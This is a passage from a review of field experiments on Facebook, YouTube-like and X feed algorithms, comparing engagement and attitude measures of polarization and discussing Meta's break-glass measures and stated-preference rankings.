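The third experiment examined the echo chamber, the idea that people become more partisan because their feeds mostly repeat their own views. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of half of 23,377 people. Facebook's classifier labelled a source like-minded if it was on the same side of politics as the user, and cross-cutting if it was on the other side. Because the label depended on the source and not the subject of the post, cooking tips from a conservative uncle counted as like-minded content for a conservative.

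Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 of 267 posts on a typical day) and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw (92 of 255). Cross-cutting content made up 20.7% of the control group's feed and 27.9% of the treatment group's, and sources with no clear leaning accounted for the rest of the difference.

Time spent on Facebook hardly changed (−0.02 SD, 95% interval −0.050 to 0.004), but what people did there clearly did. The table shows total actions separately from actions per post seen. All effects are in SD, with 95% intervals in brackets.

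| Action | Total | Rate per post seen |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, likes and reactions, like-minded posts | −0.24 (−0.27 to −0.22) | +0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) |
| Comments and reshares, like-minded posts | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.10) | +0.13 (0.08 to 0.17) |
| Clicks, likes and reactions, cross-cutting posts | +0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | −0.06 (−0.07 to −0.04) |
| Comments and reshares, cross-cutting posts | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01) |

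Every total moved in the opposite direction from its rate. A researcher who measured polarization by how participants' clicks were spread over the two sides would have found that they had become less partisan, but measuring it by how eagerly they responded to each post would have shown the opposite.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that people seek out material that fits their views, so they respond more readily to the like-minded posts that remain. The selection of posts may also have contributed. If the like-minded posts that remained after the demotion were those with the highest predicted engagement, their average appeal would have risen without any change in the user.

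The surveys supported neither reading. Nyhan and colleagues had chosen eight main attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims that favoured the person's own party. None changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111), but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. If the rise was real, seeing less from their own side made people slightly more consistent partisans, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect.

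These figures allow a rough check of how well engagement could stand in for opinion. Under Prentice's condition, everything a feed does to opinion must show up in the proxy. If the relation between the two is also a straight line, then

effect on opinion = r × effect on the proxy

where both effects are in SD and r is the correlation between proxy and opinion across people. Suppose that clicks, likes and reactions on like-minded posts have a correlation of 0.2 with affective polarization. The fall of 0.24 SD in those actions would then predict a fall of 0.048 SD in polarization. The actual estimate was smaller than that, and Nyhan and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change of 0.019 SD among their participants. The correlation of 0.2 is invented, but a real one of that size, found in ordinary platform data, would have led a forecaster to expect an effect that did not arrive.

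### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the study, Meta was also changing the feed that the control groups saw. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the paper on the chronological feed did not report these measures. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm keeps out untrustworthy content, although the chronological feed was compared partly with an emergency version of that algorithm.

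Bagchi and colleagues used a different set of data from Meta and found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November. The disputed paper had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This means that if the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

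That calculation is only an illustration, because election day came almost six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets rated poorly for accuracy, while the original paper counted posts by sources that had been reported at least twice for misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

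Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, reports that the original researchers stand by their methods and results, and say they always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but they consider this warning insufficient given that the control feed changed during the experiment.

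Jackson helped to write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced the distribution of suspected hate speech in proportion to the classifier's confidence, so a post rated 70% likely to break the rules lost 70% of its distribution. On 30 November Meta withdrew another measure, aimed at posts with keywords about voter fraud, and in early December it withdrew the hate speech measure. The control feed may therefore have changed several times before the experiment ended on 23 December.

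This is a strong objection to general claims about "the algorithm". If Facebook's ordinary ranking shows people more inflammatory falsehoods than its emergency ranking did, replacing the ordinary ranking with a chronological feed might have improved attitudes more than the experiment suggests. But the objection does much less to explain why time spent changed while measured opinion did not, because Meta's time records and the surveys covered people using the same feeds during the same weeks. In the other two experiments, the treatment groups still had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency measures presumably affected both the treatment and control groups.

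### A copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations

The Meta experiments mostly reduced the material that critics blame for polarization. Nyhan and colleagues say they avoided increasing it for ethical reasons, and warn that adding like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested an increase, with 8,883 Americans on a website that looked and worked like YouTube. The experiments used real videos, about gun control in the first and the minimum wage in the other three.

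In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the policy and returned a week later to watch videos. Each participant started with a "seed" video and chose each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video and could like, dislike or save it. Afterwards they answered the policy questions again.

The researchers took their recommendations from YouTube's own and varied how many shared the political leaning of the video the person had just watched. In the balanced system, two of the four recommended videos shared that leaning and two opposed it. In the slanted system, three shared it and one opposed it. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a liberal or conservative one chosen at random.

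Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system raised the liberal share of the videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Picking videos at random would have produced shifts of about the same size, so these shifts don't show that people moved deeper into their own political camps.

To see why, let p be the chance that the current video is liberal. Under the slanted system, the chance that a random pick from the next four is liberal is

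0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A person who starts with a liberal video (p = 1) has a 75% chance of choosing another at the first step, then 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1%. The average over the four choices is 61.7%. Under the balanced system the chance is 50% at every step, so the slanted system adds about 12 points even if the viewer's politics have no effect on the choices. Liu and colleagues give the same figure for random choice.

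Preferences did play some part. In every group of liberals and conservatives, people chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict. In a separate test, participants guessed each video's leaning from the thumbnail, channel name and view count shown on the recommendation page. They did better than chance overall, but liberal videos on gun control were particularly hard to identify, so some clicks on those videos would have come from people who didn't know which side they were choosing.

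Watch time, which averaged 23 minutes a session, changed a lot in two groups of moderates. In the first experiment, those who began with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less on the site under the slanted system. In the third, those who began with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer under it. Liu and colleagues suggest that their moderates leaned somewhat liberal, so a conservative video followed by three conservative suggestions may have put them off.

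Policy opinions changed little. The researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted system had a significant effect in only two groups, both in the third experiment. Compared with the balanced system, it left conservatives 0.03 higher on the index and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 higher.

Among the moderates, then, watch time changed significantly in two groups, and opinion changed significantly only in a third. Anyone using watch time to identify the groups whose opinions had changed would have picked the wrong ones, although with so many comparisons, some of these results could be due to chance.

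A poor questionnaire is also unlikely to explain the absence of effects, because people's answers did vary with what they watched. Under the slanted system, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. Some of these differences were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the researchers could detect.

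The fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a recommendation system leads viewers to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, although almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

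The team also analysed the transcripts of videos that YouTube recommended, and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate. These recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history, so they may differ from what a devoted viewer of extreme channels sees.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

Nyhan and colleagues used equivalence tests to find which effect sizes their data were incompatible with. They ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on each of the eight main attitudes, and effects of 0.18 standard deviations or more on 18 further outcomes.

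On a feeling thermometer whose answers have an SD of 20 degrees, 0.12 SD is 2.4 degrees. The experiment on X that ranked hostile posts lower changed warmth towards the other party by 2.1 degrees. The published limits therefore don't rule out an effect of that size among Facebook's users.

Stray and colleagues describe the Meta results as "robust null effects" on polarization, but the fall they found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 0.027 SD, is less than a quarter of the 0.12 SD limit. The limits are that wide because Nyhan and colleagues weighted the answers to represent all of Facebook's American users, and counting some people's answers more heavily than others' makes an estimate less precise. Among the participants themselves, the smallest detectable change in affective polarization was 0.019 SD, so a change of 0.027 SD would probably have shown up. Fewer like-minded posts therefore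 seem to have had less effect on the participants than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's new rankings had in that study, but the two results are compatible for Facebook users in general.

Figures like 0.019 need some care. A minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find in, usually, 80% of repetitions, and it equals about 2.8 standard errors. It describes the study's sensitivity, whereas a confidence interval shows which effects the results exclude. Liu and colleagues report minimum detectable effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on their index from 0 to 1. In the experiment on gun control, they also report that the slanted system moved conservatives' opinions by at most 0.04. One step on a five-point question is worth 0.25, so opinions would shift by 0.04 on average if 16% of conservatives moved one step on every question.

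These limits all apply to averages. If 10% of users became more polarized by 1 SD and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.1 SD, which is within the limit of 0.12. If only 1% did, the average would rise by 0.01 SD, but that would still be 2.3 million of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020.

Both teams looked for such groups. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 combinations of outcomes and subgroups, defined by characteristics such as ideology, political sophistication and earlier exposure to like-minded content, and found no significant effect in any. Liu and colleagues checked age, education, interest in politics and use of YouTube. A susceptible minority could still exist if its members share something else, such as loneliness or a recent personal crisis.

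Neither set of experiments can exclude effects that take years to appear. A session on the copy of YouTube lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues defend this length by noting that the median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal was 101 seconds, and that shorter videos than theirs have shifted opinions on immigration and welfare. This is good evidence that 23 minutes can be long enough to change opinions, but it doesn't show what 23 minutes a day would do over a year. The Meta experiments lasted much longer, but their participants had already been using Facebook. The researchers interviewed in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) suspected that switching off an algorithm may not undo a lasting effect of earlier exposure.

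### Clicks and watch histories as measures of polarization

Many studies of polarisation and radicalisation have only behavioural records. Liu and colleagues discuss an influential one by Ribeiro and others, which followed nearly six million commenters across 349 YouTube channels. People who commented on the milder far-right and adjacent channels were more likely to comment later on the most extreme ones. The records contain no measure of attitudes, and they cannot separate the influence of YouTube's recommendations from the preferences people already had. Someone whose comments moved from mild channels to extreme ones may have been radicalised along the way, or may have held extreme views from the start and taken time to find channels that matched them.

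Experiments can solve the first of these problems without touching the second. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, describe a ranking experiment, first released as a preprint in 2025, in which hundreds of participants chose news articles from a list. Articles and participants each had a political stance from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right). The outcome was

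audience polarization = mean stance of articles clicked by right-leaning users − mean stance of articles clicked by left-leaning users

If right-leaning users click articles with an average stance of 1.2 and left-leaning users click articles with an average of −1.1, audience polarization is 2.3. The highest possible value is 4.

After clicking on an article, a participant could "highlight" it, the experiment's equivalent of a like or share. Popular articles moved up the list for later participants. In one version, a click added 1 to an article's popularity, a highlight added nothing, and everyone saw the same list. In the other, a highlight added a large bonus, and the left, centre and right saw separate lists. People with extreme views highlighted more often than moderates, so their favourite articles rose to the top of their side's list, where moderates on that side clicked on them too.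 Audience polarization was higher in the second version, both in the experiment and in computer simulations.

The position of an article is enough to produce such a rise. In the model, the chance that a user clicks an article is proportional to

β^(N − r) × C

where N is the number of articles, r is the article's position in the list, β is how many times more attention each position gets than the one below it, and C is how much a user with that stance favours articles of the given stance. Take an invented list with one moderate right-wing article (+1) and one extreme one (+2), and a right-leaning user who favours the moderate article by 0.3 to 0.2. Let β be 2.

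With the moderate article on top, its weight is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the extreme article's is 0.2. The user picks the moderate article 75% of the time, and the average stance of their clicks is 1.25. If the articles swap places, the weights become 0.3 for the moderate article and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the extreme one. The user then picks the extreme article 57% of the time, and the average rises to 1.57. If left-leaning users see the mirror image of each list, audience polarization rises from 2.50 to 3.14. C is the same in both cases, so nobody's preferences have changed.

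In all of D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, each user has a fixed stance and fixed preferences, so any increase in audience polarization happens without anyone changing their opinion. They write that they study consumption, not attitudes, and do not assess lasting changes of opinion. They add that earlier work suggests such consumption can reinforce people's views over time.

It may do so, and what people read also matters because it determines which publishers earn money and which stories politicians feel they must answer. But because the measure has "polarization" in its name, readers can easily mistake a finding about lists of articles for one about people's opinions. On the copy of YouTube, the share of liberal videos among conservatives' choices fell by 12 percentage points, but in two of the three experiments their policy opinions did not measurably change.

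A better test would show everyone the same material, as the Tsinghua experiment did with its laboratory videos. After several weeks with one of the two rankings, participants would all choose from the same articles, listed in the same random order, and report their opinion on the issue again.

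## Switching X's algorithm on and off

In Meta's experiments, researchers took algorithmic feeds away from people who had already used them, perhaps for years, so they could not see what happens when someone starts using one. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so outside researchers could test switching in either direction without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed reported more engagement and expressed more conservative opinions. This is the strongest case so far of engagement and opinion changing together.

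### Two experiments in one

The polling company YouGov recruited active American users of X in July 2023, about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump. In a first survey, 76% said they used the default algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

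Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed where they were. Comparing them gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Among those who had started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed, which gives the effect of switching it off. The researchers estimated both effects with one equation:

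Y = α + β₁(started chronological × assigned algorithmic) + β₂(started algorithmic × assigned chronological) + β₃(started algorithmic) + controls + error

Y is an outcome such as an opinion index, and each bracket equals 1 for the people it describes and 0 for everyone else. β₁ is the effect of switching the algorithm on, and β₂ is the effect of switching it off. β₃ accounts for the average difference between people who started on different feeds, so β₁ and β₂ are based only on comparisons between people who started on the same feed.

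Both effects are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. Excluding people who didn't keep to their assigned feed could bias the comparison, because someone who gives up on the "For you" feed after two days may well have different politics from someone who stays.

Including participants who didn't stick to their assigned feed dilutes the estimated effect. About 85% of participants said they had stuck to their feed always or most of the time. If that was true in both groups and the rest used the other feed, the groups' actual use differed by only 70 percentage points. An intention-to-treat effect of 0.12 SD would then mean an effect of 0.12 ÷ 0.70, or 0.17 SD, among people who complied. Gauthier and colleagues describe the intention-to-treat and complier estimates as very similar. The dilution affects engagement and opinion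 alike, so it matters little for comparing them.

### Opinions shifted when the algorithm came on

All effects in the table are in standard deviations (SD), with 95% intervals or p-values in brackets. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative or pro-Kremlin opinions, or more polarization.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.140 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.055 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
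| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.035 (p = 0.15) |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | +0.083 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.000 (p = 0.99) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.123 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.007 (p = 0.77) |
| All policy and news opinions | +0.124 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.017 (p = 0.45) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (p = 0.82) | +0.002 (p = 0.88) |

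Most of these outcomes are indexes, which are weighted sums of several survey answers, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The researchers built the index of all policy and news opinions to guard against singling out a chance result from many questions.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on opinion are small by conventional standards but took only seven weeks to appear. They seem to come from Republicans and Independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

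Neither experiment found a change in affective polarization. A researcher who had asked only how warmly people felt towards the two parties would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect, and missed its effect on opinions about Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, although they note that the experiment with hostile posts on X did change them. The p-value for switching the algorithm on implies an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD, which rules out a change as large as the one in policy opinions but not one as small as the 0.027 SD found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

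The polarization index also seems to leave out Independents, who belong to one of the groups whose policy opinions moved. It covers only 3,337 people. Most of the people missing from it are in the combined group of Republicans and Independents, where the count drops from 2,659 to 1,059, about the number of Republicans alone.

The shift in opinion should be treated with caution because the researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey. They inferred the shift from a difference between groups at the end. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, and adjusting for people's party, background and use of X barely changed the results. But nobody can check whether the 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed already held slightly more liberal views on these subjects in July.

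The other reason is that the result depends on splitting participants by their starting feed. The experiment's public registration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), describes a single comparison between people assigned to the two feeds and does not mention the split. Weighting the two experiments by their size roughly estimates what that comparison would have found. The estimate for opinion is 0.25 × 0.124 − 0.75 × 0.017, or about 0.02 SD, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.06. The estimate for engagement is 0.25 × 0.140 + 0.75 × 0.055, or about 0.08 SD, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.13. The headline result would have been the same as Meta's, that the algorithm raises engagement but has no clear effect on opinion.

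Splitting the results by starting feed was still reasonable, because switching the algorithm on and switching it off are different changes, and the researchers had recorded each user's starting feed before assigning anyone. The contrast is also hard to attribute to chance. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in 250.

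### Engagement rose without showing a direction

The engagement index came from the surveys, not from X's logs. For example, 82.1% of the people who switched the algorithm on said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People remember their screen time poorly, and these participants knew which feed they were on. The registered plan included data on posts, reposts and likes from participants' public accounts, but the published article reports effects only on whom they followed.

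The PsyPost article reports that posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed. Those likes came from everyone on X, so the difference shows that the algorithm picks popular posts. It doesn't show that participants pressed "like" more often, although the article offers it as an example of their higher engagement.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) provides better evidence on that point. Researchers logged the behaviour of 243 American users of X in late 2023, who were assigned to spend one week on each feed, in random order. In the algorithmic week they loaded about 709 more posts, and liked, reposted or commented on about 20 more, so the rise in reported engagement was probably real. They were no more satisfied with X in one week than in the other. The experiment did not test whether anyone's political opinions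 changed.

Even a perfect log of use could not have shown which way opinions moved, because people may use X more whether the posts they see are conservative or liberal. In 2023 its algorithm happened to favour conservative posts. An algorithm that favoured equally absorbing liberal posts could have produced the same 0.14 SD increase in use while moving opinion to the left. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi similarly says that ranking by engagement could amplify other political orientations in other countries.

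People may also use a feed more because it annoys them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's algorithmic feed showed left-leaning users 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed did, with no significant increase for right-leaning users.

Quattrociocchi also suggests that opinions shifted because of increased engagement and amplification rather than direct persuasion. The engagement explanation is doubtful, because the effects on opinion remained when Gauthier and colleagues repeated their analysis holding constant how much people reported using X by the end of the study. This is close to a test of Prentice's condition, which requires that the feed make no further difference to opinion once the proxy is known, and reported use did not meet that condition. The test is imperfect because the feed itself affected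 how much people used X, and adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias.

When the algorithm was switched on, engagement rose by 0.140 SD and conservatism by 0.124 SD, or 0.89 SD of conservatism for every 1 SD of engagement. When it was switched off, engagement fell by 0.055 SD. If the same ratio had held, conservatism would have fallen by about 0.05 SD. Instead it rose by 0.017 SD, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. The ratio is very uncertain, and the fall in engagement may be due to chance. Still, an analyst who had learned from the first group that engagement and conservatism rise together would have predicted the second group's change in opinion poorly.

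### The accounts people followed

After the second survey, 2,387 participants let the researchers look up which accounts they followed. A language model classified these accounts by political leaning and type. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts (+0.17 SD, 0.03 to 0.31) and, in particular, more conservative political activists (+0.18 SD, 0.05 to 0.32). They did not follow significantly more or fewer liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

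The article reports an increase of 3.7 percentage points (0.5 to 7.0), from 8.0% to 11.7%, in the chance of following any conservative account. The interval looks too narrow for a yes-or-no outcome at these levels, which would have a margin of about 5 points either way instead of 3.3 with only 556 people in the comparison. Another chart in the article labels the outcome "conservative share", so the figures are more likely to be the average share of people's followed accounts that were conservative. Both readings show an increase.

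An analyst with these lists would have guessed correctly that opinion had moved to the right. Follows can show the direction of a change because the accounts have political leanings, so the analyst can count each side separately. Under Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, follows are also a better indicator of opinion than likes, because choosing to hear from a conservative activist every day is closer to a general political opinion than liking one post is.

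Exposure alone doesn't easily explain the rise in follows of conservative activists. The algorithm showed people more conservative accounts, which they could have followed without any change of opinion, but it also showed them more liberal activists. Liberal activists' share of posts rose by 3.1 percentage points and conservative activists' by 2.8, yet only follows of conservative activists rose. However, liberal participants may already have followed the liberal activists they liked.

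Following an account does not always mean agreeing with it, either. In a 2018 experiment, Christopher Bail and others paid Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted messages from the other political side. According to *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), the Republicans had become substantially more conservative after a month, while the change among Democrats was not significant. Anyone who took the new follow as a sign that those Republicans were moving left would have been wrong. A freely chosen follow is better evidence of opinion than a paid one, but journalists and critics also choose to follow people they oppose.

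Following an account changes what a user sees next, while a like or a minute of viewing has little lasting effect for the user. Follows could therefore have caused part of the shift in opinion as well as reflecting it. To isolate their effect, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded the contents of participants' chronological feeds, even when they were using the algorithmic feed. A chronological feed shows only followed accounts, so any difference in its contents must come from follows.

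At the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had not. The share by conservative activists was 6.1 points higher (1.0 to 11.3). The groups' feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment, which suggests that their follow lists started out alike. Only 599 participants in the whole study ran the extension at the end, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

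Follows are therefore the most promising behavioural measure in any of the feed experiments, but they have not been tested as a substitute for asking people their opinions. They would meet Prentice's condition if the algorithm affected opinion only through follows, but it also showed people posts from strangers, which could have influenced them directly. The article does not report whether people with similar follow lists still differed in opinion according to their assigned feed, or whether those who added conservative accounts were the ones whose opinions were more conservative. An effect on follows would also take several weeks and many people to detect, because most users seldom change whom they follow.

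### Why switching off did not undo the shift

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by persistence. The algorithm introduces people to conservative activists, some people follow them, and the follows remain when the algorithm goes off. Those people then go on seeing the same activists in their chronological feeds, and their opinions stay where they are. The raw averages for the four groups fit this account well:

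| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Conservative accounts followed | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who had used the algorithmic feed at any point that year, before or during the experiment, ended up with similar opinions. Only those who used the chronological feed throughout differed. The content of the feeds is consistent with this pattern. Switching the algorithm off brought people more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but did not significantly change the amount of conservative content.

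The table also fits less interesting explanations. Only one group stands apart, and chance would produce much the same pattern if the 626 people in that group happened to be slightly more liberal. People on the chronological feed had also chosen it over the default, and they were a little older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. The researchers reweighted the data to adjust for such differences and found the same asymmetry, but they concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one.

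No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment did not measure whether opinion changes caused by switching it on last after it is switched off. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that continued follows explain the asymmetry, but the article itself says only that they help to explain it, and the evidence supports no more than that. Opinions might also persist on their own. For example, someone persuaded by seven weeks of posts that the investigations into Trump are unfair may not change their mind when the posts stop.

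A longer experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for people who use the chronological feed, switch it off again after seven weeks, and restore the original follow lists of a random half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the newly followed accounts were sustaining the change. Recruiting people new to X would also help, since many who chose the chronological feed had probably tried the default algorithmic feed first and may have kept some of the accounts they found there.

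If the persistence argument is right, the null results from Meta don't rule out that Facebook's algorithm influenced opinions years earlier, through the groups and Pages it led people to join. This is a conjecture, because nobody has run the switching-on experiment on Facebook.

Other critics think that experiments on individuals measure the wrong thing. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from engagement ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the messages available to everyone. Users of both feeds would encounter those messages, so comparing the two groups would miss much of the effect.

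In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) looked for collective effects in a simulation fitted to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, a chronological feed modestly reduced retweets and made the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlap more. But the simulation takes what politicians and outlets post as given, so it leaves out the effect that Clementson describes. It also measures segregation by retweets, not opinions.

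X has also changed since 2023, and Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, warns that the results could be different today. The algorithm still appears to favor right-leaning content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* found 23% more right-leaning content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and no significant increase in left-leaning content. It measured what the feeds contained, so finding out whether they still change users' opinions would take another survey.

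## People engage with posts they say they do not want

In most of the feed experiments, engagement was a poor indicator of changes in opinion, probably in part because people engage with posts for reasons other than approval. Experiments that compare groups of users can't easily show this, because they don't record what each person thought of each post. Other researchers have collected posts from people's real feeds and asked those people what they thought of each one.

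### Two versions of the same Twitter feed

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about every tweet, which took about half an hour. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both sets.

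Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, choosing "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

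The table combines the published effects with raw averages from the supplement to an earlier version, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The scales run from 0 to 4 for emotions, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better) for feelings about each side, and from −1 (no) to +1 (yes) for wanting to see similar tweets. Non-political tweets count as zero for hostility and for feelings about each side.

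| Outcome | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Feeling about opposing side | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Feeling about own side | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Wants similar tweets (all) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
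| Wants similar tweets (political only) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more hostile tweets than the chronological feed did, and those tweets left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents. Readers also wanted the political tweets the ranking chose less than those in the chronological feed. All of these effects were statistically significant. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

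The differences look larger in standard deviations (SD) than in raw averages because the researchers divided each effect by the spread of people's averages over about ten tweets, which vary much less than reactions to single tweets. An effect of 0.47 SD on the tweet author's anger is only a fifth of a step on a five-step scale.

People wanted most of the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked, but they wanted them a little less than what they would have seen without it. An average of 0.47 would result if, for example, they wanted 60% of the picked tweets, were indifferent to 27% and did not want 13%.

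Milli and colleagues also did not record whether participants in the audit liked or replied to the tweets they rated, so they had to infer what attracts engagement from the tweets Twitter selected. Twitter could select tweets from strangers, whereas the chronological set came only from followed accounts. Some political tweets may therefore have been unwelcome because of who wrote them, not because the ranking rewards anger.

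### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then put together a hypothetical feed based on users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's feed.

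Most of the new feed's improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. It had about as many attacks on their opponents as before. Tweets in the new feed and in Twitter's ranking did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. A platform that asked users whether they wanted to see a post would learn more about what they want, but showing them those posts might not improve their opinion of their opponents.

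The researchers found a partial remedy in changing how ties are broken. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so a tie-breaking rule can change a feed considerably without overriding anyone's answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostility in the feed fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side.

In this exercise, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had already picked half of them for engagement. A platform can choose from far more, and might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. The researchers also ranked each tweet by the survey answer its reader had given, whereas a platform would have to predict most of the answers because few users fill in surveys.

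In an earlier study of Facebook, Amanda Agan and others found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to others of their own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a more deliberate choice, in which case asking people to reflect would not remove it.

### The values people hold and the posts X promotes

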